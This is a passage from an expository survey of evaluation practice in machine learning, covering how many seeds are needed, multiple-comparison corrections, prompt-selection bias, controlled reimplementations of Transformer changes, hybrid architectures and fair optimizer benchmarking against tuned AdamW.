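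Reimers and Gurevych's two taggers have a pooled standard deviation of 0.21 points. Detecting a gain of 0.5 points therefore takes 15.7 × 0.0441 / 0.25 = 2.8 runs per system, which rounds up to 3, and detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes 18. The 0.27-point gain that Ma and Hovy reported would have taken about 10 runs of each system. For BERT on RTE, the standard deviation was 6.9 points, mainly because some runs failed to learn, so detecting even a one-point gain would take about 750 runs per system.

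The rule is optimistic for few runs, because the 1.96 assumes that researchers know the true standard deviation, when in practice they estimate it from the same runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain that the t-test accounts for this by using a threshold that depends on the number of runs. With three runs per system, the threshold is 2.78, and the power to detect the 0.5-point gain drops from 80% to about 60%. A fourth run per system brings the power back to about 80%. With three runs, the true standard deviation could also plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. That uncertainty applies to the noise floor that Zhao and colleagues estimated from three seeds.

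Colas and colleagues also describe a false alarm. They compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms, with five seeds each, and got a p-value of 0.031, which counts as significant. Two equally good algorithms would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, and these two in fact perform equally well.

Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends about 8 × variance / gain² pairs, using the variance of the difference between the two scores in a pair. If those scores are unrelated, the difference has twice the variance of a single score, and pairing saves no runs. Pairing therefore helps when both systems are tested under the same random conditions, such as the same test questions. Giving two different networks the same seed probably helps much less.

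### Testing many variants

A researcher who tries 19 worthless variants, each with a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, will on average see about one apparent success. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 0.62

Tests against a shared baseline are not independent. If the baseline scores low by chance, many variants can appear to beat it, so false successes tend to come in groups.

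The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false success at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on one another. The stricter threshold also lowers power. The constant in the rule rises from 15.7 to about 29.6, so detecting a 0.2-point gain between the taggers takes 33 runs per system instead of 18.

Dodge and colleagues' analysis of BERT shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. For each task, they compared the seeds with the best and worst average scores, separately for initial weights and data order, and all eight differences were significant at 5%. But the best and worst of 25 seeds are the most extreme of 300 possible pairs. If the printed p-values are uncorrected, as they appear to be, only two differences, initial weights on MRPC and data order on SST, remain significant after a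 Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. The correction is strict here, but the evidence that some seeds are reliably better is weaker than eight significant results suggest.

### The winner's curse

Developers of systems built on large language models often try many prompts (instructions to the model) and report the best one's score on the same questions they used to choose it. That score partly reflects luck, so it tends to be too high, a bias called the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this bias in simulations with 500 questions in which every prompt had the same true accuracy, 59.6%. Of two identical systems, one always got three prompts and the other got between 3 and 50.

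| Prompts tried for the other system | Overstatement of its best score | How often it appeared to win |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts, roughly as the square root of its logarithm, and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. An ordinary confidence interval around the winning prompt's score does not correct the bias, because it is centered on the inflated score. In a related simulation with 50 equally good candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time.

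Their correction, SIREN, starts after the search for prompts has ended:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates, and take a separate pool of questions.
2. Split the pool in half at random. Score every candidate on one half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Apply those weights to the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat for ten random splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times, counting each question's effect on both the scores and the choice of weights.

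Zhang and colleagues tested this with 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two automatic prompt-search methods and four search budgets, 176 combinations in all. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. The winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, compared with 167 for SIREN.

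Most of that gap, however, comes from the choice of reference value rather than luck. The reference value is the expected score of SIREN's weighted mixture, which gives better prompts only slightly more weight. At the setting used, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average, and any good prompt will score above it. Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the quantity it is meant to estimate. By that measure, winner reporting was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN by 0.24, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases.

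The real bias was much smaller than in the simulations, probably because the shortlists had only 6 or 10 candidates, the pools had more than 1,100 questions, and some prompts really were better than others. The curse is a greater danger with hundreds of candidates and a few dozen questions. SIREN never declared a false winner in the simulations, but that result is somewhat less impressive because it declared a winner only when two confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a much stricter rule than comparing two scores.

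SIREN also does not estimate the result of repeating a search. When Zhang and colleagues reran one search ten times, the single prompt it returned scored 0.8 points higher on average than the weighted mixture. A developer who plans to use only that prompt can choose it on half of the questions and score it on the other half. In the 176 combinations, this did not overstate the scores on average, but the typical error was 1.28 points because each estimate used only half of the questions.

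## Testing architecture changes in one codebase

Developers usually test a new design in their own code, on their own data and with settings they tuned themselves, so almost every confound described so far can affect the gain they report. In 2021 and again in 2026, researchers rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase and trained them with one recipe. Most of the changes produced no measurable gain.

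### The parts of a Transformer

In each layer of a Transformer, which works on one vector per token, attention lets a token draw on the others. It gives every other token a relevance score s, converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the tokens' vectors in proportion to those weights:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Softmax makes the weights add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others, and one very relevant token can get nearly all of it. A feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately, expanding it, applying a simple nonlinear function (the activation function) and reducing it to its original size. Residual connections add the input of the attention and feed-forward layers to their outputs, so each layer only has to learn a correction. Normalization rescales the vectors to keep their values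 from growing or shrinking as they pass through the stack.

### Changes to a 223-million-parameter model

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why so few published changes to the Transformer had been widely adopted. They tested 51 variants of a baseline, the original Transformer with two updates that were already common. The baseline had 223 million parameters, with 12 layers to read the input and 12 to write the output. On English-to-German translation it scored 26.6 BLEU, against 26.4 for an original Transformer of similar size, so it was a reasonable standard for comparison.

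The researchers first trained each variant to restore missing stretches of web text, over about 34 billion tokens. They then trained it on SuperGLUE (a set of English-understanding tests), on writing one-sentence news summaries, and on answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each variant from scratch on the translation task. They kept the data and nearly all the hyperparameters the same, and matched either the number of parameters or the number of arithmetic operations. They used a different optimizer for two variants that did badly with the standard one. To measure noise, they ran every variant five times for an eighth of the full training length.

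The baseline finished with a loss of 1.838, and 15 of the 51 variants finished lower. Ten of those were lower by more than 0.015, about three times the baseline's standard deviation in the short runs.

- Five used gated feed-forward layers, in which one transformed copy of the vector scales another.
- One used RMS normalization, a simpler way of rescaling the vectors.
- Three stored far more parameters (421 million to 1.1 billion) but used only some of them for each token.
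- One, which replaced the final softmax with a mixture of several, trained 36% more slowly.

Several of the helpful changes, including two of the three with extra parameters, originated in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The developers of those changes may have tuned them to that code, or the team's reimplementations of other changes may have been worse than the originals. The team asked the developers of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. But nobody outside the team had checked the code for most of the changes.

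The baseline's SuperGLUE score of 71.7 seems to have been low by chance. Of the 51 variants, 28 scored higher, although only 15 had a lower loss. Replacing the activation function with a similar one called GeLU left the loss unchanged at 1.838 but raised the SuperGLUE score by 4.1 points. Making the model deeper or shallower at the same size raised the score by 1.9 to 4.8 points in all four versions tested. A gain of a few points on SuperGLUE alone is therefore weak evidence that any of these changes helps.

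### Tuning the Universal Transformer

Narang and colleagues tested on one case whether it is fair to use the same recipe for every method, a dispute covered under tuning. The Universal Transformer is a Transformer that loops until a learned rule stops it. Its developers had reported that it beat the ordinary Transformer, but with the standard recipe its loss after the short training run was 2.40, higher than the baseline's 2.182.

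The researchers tried 25 configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the model's internal functions, its width and the learning-rate schedule. Only two did better than 2.40. The best reached 2.265, with 2 repetitions instead of 16 and a slightly larger model.

Tuning therefore closed 0.135 of the 0.218 gap, or about 62%. The remaining 0.083 is far larger than the noise, so the Universal Transformer lost under either recipe. Narang and colleagues argue that a truly useful change should work without careful tuning, and that if tuning were the problem, a few changes would have happened to do well with the standard settings. That is a reasonable defense of their main conclusion, but it is less convincing for variants that lost by only 0.01 or 0.02, since similar tuning might have erased those deficits.

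### Nineteen newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters

Gated feed-forward layers and RMS normalization have since become standard. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) included both in their baseline when they repeated the exercise with newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They count 20 modifications, but that includes the baseline, so they tested 19.

Every model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, which the researchers did not adapt to any method. The amount of arithmetic per training step differed by at most 0.13%. The main score was the average accuracy on 12 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and short texts. In LAMBADA, one of the tasks, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

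Three baseline runs averaged 48.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues compared each change with that average and counted a difference of more than two standard deviations as significant. By this rule, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference. The table shows the gains and losses in points, except for six changes that moved the score by half a point or less and that the researchers did not train at the larger size.

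| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Removes attention weights below an equal share | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes after the feed-forward layer instead of before it | +0.67 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the vectors that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalizes both before and after each part | +0.51 | +0.99 |
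| ReLU² | Squares the activation function | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | Lowers the scores of distracting tokens | +0.45 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | Adds a different gated feed-forward layer to QK-Norm | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | Combines the two | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| LayerScale | Scales each part's output, starting near zero | −0.91 | Not run |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second, slower residual stream | −2.03 | Failed to train |
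| AttnRes | Replaces the residual connection with attention over earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with text length | −6.21 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weights each token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, two gains remained significant, those of Softpick and HybridNorm, along with five of the losses.

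The evidence for Softpick is much better than for HybridNorm. The researchers ran the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick three times each, and every other change once. Their test treats the noise as known, although they estimated it from three baseline runs. A t-test that pools the noise from all nine repeated runs gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for Softpick's three runs, well below the corrected threshold of 0.0026. For HybridNorm's single run it gives about 0.013, which would not pass. All three Softpick runs also beat all three baseline runs.

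The noise estimate is otherwise sound. Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different make of hardware and got almost the same average, 48.21 against 48.20. Scores on single tasks varied far more, with accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions differing by 2.9 points between the two runs. They contradict themselves on whether a new seed changed the order of the training data, but this probably matters little, because new starting weights alone usually produce nearly as much variation.

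### Why sigmoid attention kept its loss but not its accuracy

Sigmoid attention's final validation loss was within 2.4% of the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points. AttnRes had a much worse loss but a much smaller drop in accuracy.

| Model (1.2 billion parameters) | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2 |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2 |
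| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2 |

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by what attention has to do. Loss is an average over every token of ordinary text, and a model can predict most tokens from grammar and the nearby words. Few tokens depend on finding one particular word far back in the passage, so a model that loses this ability pays only a small penalty in loss. LAMBADA tests exactly this ability, and the sigmoid model's score on it fell from 42 to almost zero. Softmax can put nearly all the weight on one token. The sigmoid version gives each token its own weight, without competition:

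weight of token i = sigmoid(sᵢ + b) / n

The sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1, b is a learned constant, and n is the length of the text. In a text of 1,024 tokens, no token can have a weight above 1/1,024, so even a perfect lookup returns a very weak signal.

This explanation accounts for only part of the loss in accuracy. LAMBADA is one of 12 tasks, so a fall from 42 to zero lowers the average by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues put the drop on each of the other tasks at 3 to 8 points, which would bring the total to between 6 and 11 points, short of the full 16-point loss. Most of the tasks offer two to four options, so guessing would average roughly 30, and the sigmoid model's 32.2 is hardly better. That is surprisingly poor for a model whose perplexity is only 6% higher than the baseline's.

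The division by n may explain the drop in accuracy. Training passages were always 1,024 tokens long, and most test questions are probably much shorter. If n is the length of the text at hand, a question of 100 tokens produces attention weights about ten times as large as any in training. The problem would not show up in the validation loss, because the validation passages were also 1,024 tokens long. SSMax, whose accuracy fell much less, depends on text length only through log n, which falls from 6.9 at 1,024 tokens to 4.6 at 100. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by measuring the loss on short pieces of the validation text.

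They recommend evaluating changes to attention on real tasks, because a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention near the baseline. The recommendation is sensible, but the reason is a little overstated. Loss rose by 0.058, about four times the difference between the two baseline runs on different hardware, so it did show that the model was worse, but not how much worse.

### The same changes at 3 billion parameters

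Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters, again with the same recipe. Nine of the 12 finished training. HybridNorm was one of the two changes whose gains had survived correction, but its training broke down with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of the planned 44,000. The researchers attribute this to normalizing after the feed-forward layer, which lets the vectors grow with depth. The larger model has 28 layers instead of 24. They acknowledge that a different recipe might have stabilized training.

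All seven changes that were selected as possible improvements and finished training beat the baseline at this size, by 0.93 to 1.69 points. The gains were all measured against a single baseline run, so they are not independent confirmations. The gap between the baseline and the lowest of the seven scores is larger than the spread among the seven. Their average gain rose from 0.5 points at the smaller size to 1.2 at the larger one. An unusually low score in the baseline run at the larger size would produce both patterns.

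The seven gains are most likely real but somewhat inflated by an unlucky baseline run. To erase even the smallest gain, that run would have to be about 0.9 points below its true average, more than four times the standard deviation at 1.2 billion parameters, though the noise at 3 billion is unknown. Two more baseline runs, each taking about three days on two machines, would have settled the question.

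The seven changes ranked differently at the two sizes. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU had the second-smallest gain at 1.2 billion parameters and the largest at 3 billion. Softpick had the largest gain at 1.2 billion and the second-smallest at 3 billion. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven changes. A test at 1.2 billion parameters was therefore useful for finding changes that help, but not for choosing the best of them.

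### Changes that may need a larger model or another recipe

The reported gains for HyperConnections and AttnRes came from much larger models, which gives their developers a fair objection to this test. HyperConnections splits the residual connection into parallel streams that change at different speeds. According to Zhao and colleagues, its published gains came from a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and about 60 layers. A deeper model gives the streams more room to take on different roles, and sending tokens to different experts changes what the streams must carry. Zhao and colleagues also report that the developers used a separate warm-up for the weights that mix the streams.

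Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the method without the mixing at the input of each part, because their shared code gave them no access to that input. The 2-point loss is therefore weak evidence about the published design at any size.

The test followed the published equations for AttnRes, whose developers had reported gains on difficult science questions in a large mixture-of-experts model. If AttnRes needed a larger model to show gains, its deficit might be expected to shrink as the model grows, but it went from 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters to 6.7 at 3 billion. This is some evidence against scale as the explanation, though the range of sizes is narrow and neither model was a mixture of experts.

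The shared recipe may be the problem for LayerScale. The method multiplies each part's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.0001, so the parts contribute almost nothing at first. LayerScale's developers had tuned their recipe around that starting value. Zhao and colleagues suggest that under the shared recipe, the parts may have learned too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens, but they did not try other starting values.

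### Long sequences and the effect of pretraining

Some researchers have replaced attention with state-space models. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model reads a sequence in order and updates a fixed-size summary by a linear rule, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to length. Part of the evidence for these models came from Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks with long inputs. The tasks include solving nested lists of operations, judging reviews supplied letter by letter, and tracing paths through images supplied pixel by pixel. The original Transformer averaged 53.7% accuracy on the benchmark, and S4, an early state-space model, averaged 86.1%.

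Researchers had trained the models on this benchmark from random starting weights, using only the task labels. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, pointed out that hardly anyone uses Transformers that way. They first trained each model to predict hidden or upcoming pieces of the task's own training inputs, and only then on the labels. This adds no outside data, so the comparison between designs stays fair.

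| Model | Labels only | Pretrained on the task's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7 | 81.8 |
| Transformer, larger, with newer position encoding | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

S4's reported lead over the original Transformer was 32.4 points. Using a larger Transformer with a newer way of encoding positions cut the lead by 20.6 points without pretraining. Pretraining both models cut it by another 11.3, leaving 0.5 points.

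Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed number of passes through the data. When the Transformer used a fifth of those passes for pretraining, its accuracy rose from 75.0 to 84.5 on images and from 79.1 to 90.2 on reviews. S4's accuracy fell 0.7 points on images and rose 2.0 on reviews. The extra computation therefore does not explain the Transformer's improvement.

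On other tasks, more of S4's advantage survived. One test used recordings of spoken words, each a sequence of 16,000 values. When the models could read only from left to right, S4 led the Transformer by 9.1 points without pretraining and by 9.0 with it. When they could read in both directions, pretraining reduced the lead from 9.2 points to 5.0. To save computation, the researchers limited the Transformer's attention to neighboring blocks of 4,000 values, which may have lowered its accuracy. S4 also kept a practical advantage on very long inputs. On a version of the path-tracing task with 65,536 pixels, the Transformer needed too much computation to run at all, while pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1.

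### Hybrid models against a matched Transformer

Most recent alternatives keep some attention and replace the rest with recurrent layers. The most thorough matched comparison of such a hybrid with a Transformer is by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from Olmo 3, an open Transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced three of every four attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. This layer keeps a table of numbers S and updates it with each token:

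new S = old S × α(I − 2βkkᵀ) + vkᵀ

The factor α shrinks every entry in the table. The term with β weakens or reverses whatever the table holds under the token's key k, and the last term stores the new value v under that key.

The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer. The two models trained at nearly the same speed, so the hybrid saved a similar proportion of computation. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and questions that require a written answer. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five areas, by 0.8 to 3.6 points.

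The match at this size was close but not exact. The hybrid used an improved mix of training text that the developers had prepared for a larger Olmo 3 model. It also had a smoother learning-rate schedule, 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion, and a doubled batch size in the later stage. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a second study with seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, in which the data, optimizer settings and evaluation were identical. They fitted the loss of each architecture to a standard formula:

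loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants to estimate. With both exponents set to 0.22 for every architecture, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. All else equal, the Transformer therefore needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same data term. The full fit projects a ratio of 1.7 at 7 billion parameters, close to the 1.5 that the large run showed on loss. This suggests that the unmatched details of the large run did not cause most of its gain.

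The statistical case for the hybrid depends on the architectures sharing exponents. When Merrill and colleagues let each architecture have its own exponents, the intervals overlapped widely. At a large fixed amount of computation, the projected difference in loss ranged from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 against it.

They also tested Mamba2, a popular state-space design, with and without attention in every fourth layer. The table shows the average prediction error in bits per byte of text (lower is better) on questions in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

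| Architecture | 60 million | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba2 with attention | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The Mamba2 hybrid beat the Transformer at 760 million parameters but lost to it at 1 billion, so testing only the smaller size would have shown a gain. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the Transformer at every size, but its lead shrank from 0.078 to 0.013. Models with the same nominal size also differed somewhat in parameter count, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

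The reason for the hybrid's gain is uncertain. Merrill and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that hybrids can solve some problems that neither attention nor recurrent layers can solve alone. In these problems, a model must track a changing state and then use it to look something up, as a program does when it reads an item from a list. Tracking state depends on the factor of 2 in the update rule. A small hybrid without this factor failed at such problems in tests, but the billion-parameter hybrid's error on ordinary questions was about the same without the factor (0.667) as with it (0.669). Something other than state tracking may therefore explain the gain on ordinary text.

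Researchers still use matched training to test newer recurrent designs. *Mamba-3* (2026) trained its design and popular baselines at four sizes, with the same protocol and the same 100 billion tokens, and its design beat the baselines at every size.

The hybrid's largest reported gain was on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, the released hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, a difference of 14.1 points. But the two models used different techniques to handle longer texts. When the hybrid used the same technique as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9, so 6.0 points of the gain survived. The other 8.1 came from the hybrid's newer technique, which Merrill and colleagues did not apply to Olmo 3. They expect it to suit hybrids especially well, because recurrent layers already keep track of word order. At 4,000 tokens, with the same technique in both models,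 the hybrid scored 3.0 points lower than Olmo 3.

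## Comparing optimizers at the same training budget

A faster optimizer could save language-model developers a great deal of money. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a large language model. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised October 2026) lists nine new optimizers whose developers reported training at least twice as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. When Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang, who wrote the paper, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

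### What an optimizer does

At each training step, the program takes a batch of text and works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and the optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the weights. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight w: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then applies

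change in w = −η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

where η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size. A weight whose gradient is always about 0.001 moves roughly as far per step as one whose gradient is always about 1.

AdamW has been the default for nearly a decade and comes with most training software, so it is the natural baseline. It also updates each weight separately, so engineers can split the work among any number of processors.

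### How Muon differs

Muon, released in 2024, treats all the weights of a layer's matrix together. The averaged gradient for a matrix is a table of numbers with the same shape, which mathematicians can break down into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. A few strong patterns often dominate, and Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal before it updates the weights. It does this by repeating a short matrix calculation, usually five times:

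new X = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each pass changes a pattern's strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ without changing the pattern itself. After five passes, patterns with strengths of 0.1 and 0.01 end up at 0.71 and 0.70, so the weaker one moves the weights almost as far as the stronger one. Developers normally use Muon for the matrices inside the layers and AdamW for everything else, such as the table of word vectors.

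SOAP, another matrix method, records how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. It rotates the gradient into coordinates where they vary roughly independently, applies AdamW's scaling there, and rotates the result back. SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less because it does not store a running average of squared gradients.

### What "twice as fast" means

Researchers usually measure speed in training tokens:

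speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

This ratio is a compute-equivalent gain only if both optimizers use about the same compute per token. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that well-written code keeps the overhead of matrix methods below 10%.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in tokens, because the loss falls more and more slowly with more tokens. Wen and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with AdamW on about 24, 48, 97 and 193 billion tokens and got losses of 2.905, 2.836, 2.787 and 2.752. Each doubling of the tokens lowered the loss by about 0.7 times as much as the doubling before. With 193 billion tokens, Muon reached 2.748, which is 0.004 lower than AdamW. If AdamW's curve continues in the same way, it would need about 212 billion tokens to reach that loss, which would make Muon's speedup 212/193,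 or about 1.1.

### AdamW against ten rivals

Wen and colleagues trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the "Chinchilla optimum", a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Four of the alternatives to AdamW (Muon, SOAP, Scion and Kron) use matrix operations. NAdamW, MARS and Cautious change AdamW to make its updates less noisy, Lion and Adam-mini save memory, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss with respect to each weight.

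They tuned by coordinate descent. Starting from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. This search can miss settings that help only in combination, but it lowered the AdamW baseline's loss on the 300-million model from 3.298 to 3.263. That drop of 0.035 is almost as large as the 0.040 by which tuned Muon beat tuned AdamW at that size.

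Many earlier studies took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a model of about 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The papers that introduced Sophia, MARS, Cautious and two other optimizers used similar baselines. An optimizer that is twice as fast as such a baseline may therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

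The table shows the final loss with 8 times the Chinchilla optimum.

| Model size | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | SOAP | Muon's lead over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.039 | 3.032 | 3.030 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.900 | 2.899 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 | 0.004 |

The matrix methods were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, and the other optimizers averaged less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup for Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, the same as for NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW. The lower loss also no longer improved accuracy. Over ten language tasks, AdamW averaged 67.2%, Muon 67.0% and NAdamW 66.7%.

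The 1.1 figure is not very precise, because a loss difference of 0.003, the smallest improvement that counted during tuning, corresponds to about 7% more tokens at that point on AdamW's curve. At the largest size, 1.2 billion parameters, the researchers ran a full search for AdamW at the Chinchilla optimum but predicted the other optimizers' settings from smaller models. SOAP's single run there did much worse than AdamW, with a loss of 2.940 against 2.905, probably because the predicted settings were poor. Some of the decline in speedup may therefore come from the other optimizers getting less tuning.

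### Why loss curves cross late in training

Developers usually train with a high learning rate and lower it toward zero by the end. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting, which raises the loss. As the rate falls, they overshoot less and the loss drops quickly, but by different amounts for different optimizers. An optimizer that leads halfway through training can therefore finish behind. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times in this phase, and found that changing only the weight decay could speed up early progress but make the loss level off sooner.

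A checkpoint from halfway through a 100-billion-token run is also not equivalent to a finished 50-billion-token run, because the learning rate has not yet come down. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

Kaddour and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, in *No Train No Gain*. They tested several methods meant to shorten training, including layer skipping, selecting the most useful training examples, and the optimizers Lion and Sophia. On BERT and T5 models with up to 220 million parameters, the gains vanished when the baseline's learning rate fully decayed within the same budget.

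The same two problems, a weak baseline and unfinished runs, help explain the best-known claim about Muon. Muon's original release reported a 1.3-fold speedup. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, then reported a twofold speedup. It also published Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025). Wen and colleagues point out that Moonshot gave AdamW a learning rate of 0.0008 to 0.0009 on models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, whereas they settled on 0.002 after their own search at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot's mixture-of-experts comparison also used models from training runs in which the learning rate had not fully decayed.

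*Muon* (2025), a study of the optimizer in models with newer attention designs, also reports that Muon needs only 48% to 52% of AdamW's computation. The study reused AdamW's hyperparameters for Muon, which is fair only if they were good for AdamW.

### A benchmark with a different ranking

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, draws on 2,900 training runs and ranks the optimizers differently. On a 720-million-parameter model, AdEMAMix and MARS, both variants of AdamW, performed best. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients, and MARS corrects each gradient using its change since the previous step. SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind in longer ones.

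Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor methods that average out noise. The most thoroughly tuned runs in the other benchmark used 16,000 or 131,000 tokens per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Batch size could explain AdEMAMix's lead but not MARS's, because MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as they grew. MARS also beat Muon on the 720-million-parameter model, where the batches contained a million tokens.

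Tuning, the other proposed cause, is more convincing for the larger models. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found in their searches at a similar size that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best. On a 124-million-parameter model, Semenov and colleagues got the best results for SOAP and a version of Muon at 0.002, the highest rate in the sweep, so the best rates for these optimizers may be higher still. But Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so we can't tell from their results whether Muon would beat it under their settings.

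The two studies agree that the baseline needs substantial weight decay and a learning rate that falls nearly to zero. Semenov and colleagues revisited SOAP's published lead over AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model. The original comparison had used little weight decay, an extra term in the loss and a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak. With more weight decay, no extra term and a final learning rate of 1% of the peak, AdamW outperformed SOAP.

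### Lower loss and better answers

The optimizer with the lowest loss does not always produce the most useful model. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW, Lion and Sophia on 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on 60 billion tokens. For each combination of optimizer and architecture, they tried 365 settings on a 50-million-parameter model. They then transferred the best settings to the large model, using rules that adjust the learning rate and starting weights to its width.

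When the training text contained no repeats, AdamW had both the lowest loss and the best accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. When the models made five passes through 12 billion tokens, Sophia had the lowest loss with a GPT-style architecture, but AdamW still scored best on the tests. Lion took the least computing time. Schlotthauer and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat runs with new seeds, so small differences may be due to chance. Their results are only weak evidence that AdamW produces better models at the same loss.

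### Equal time and small tuning budgets

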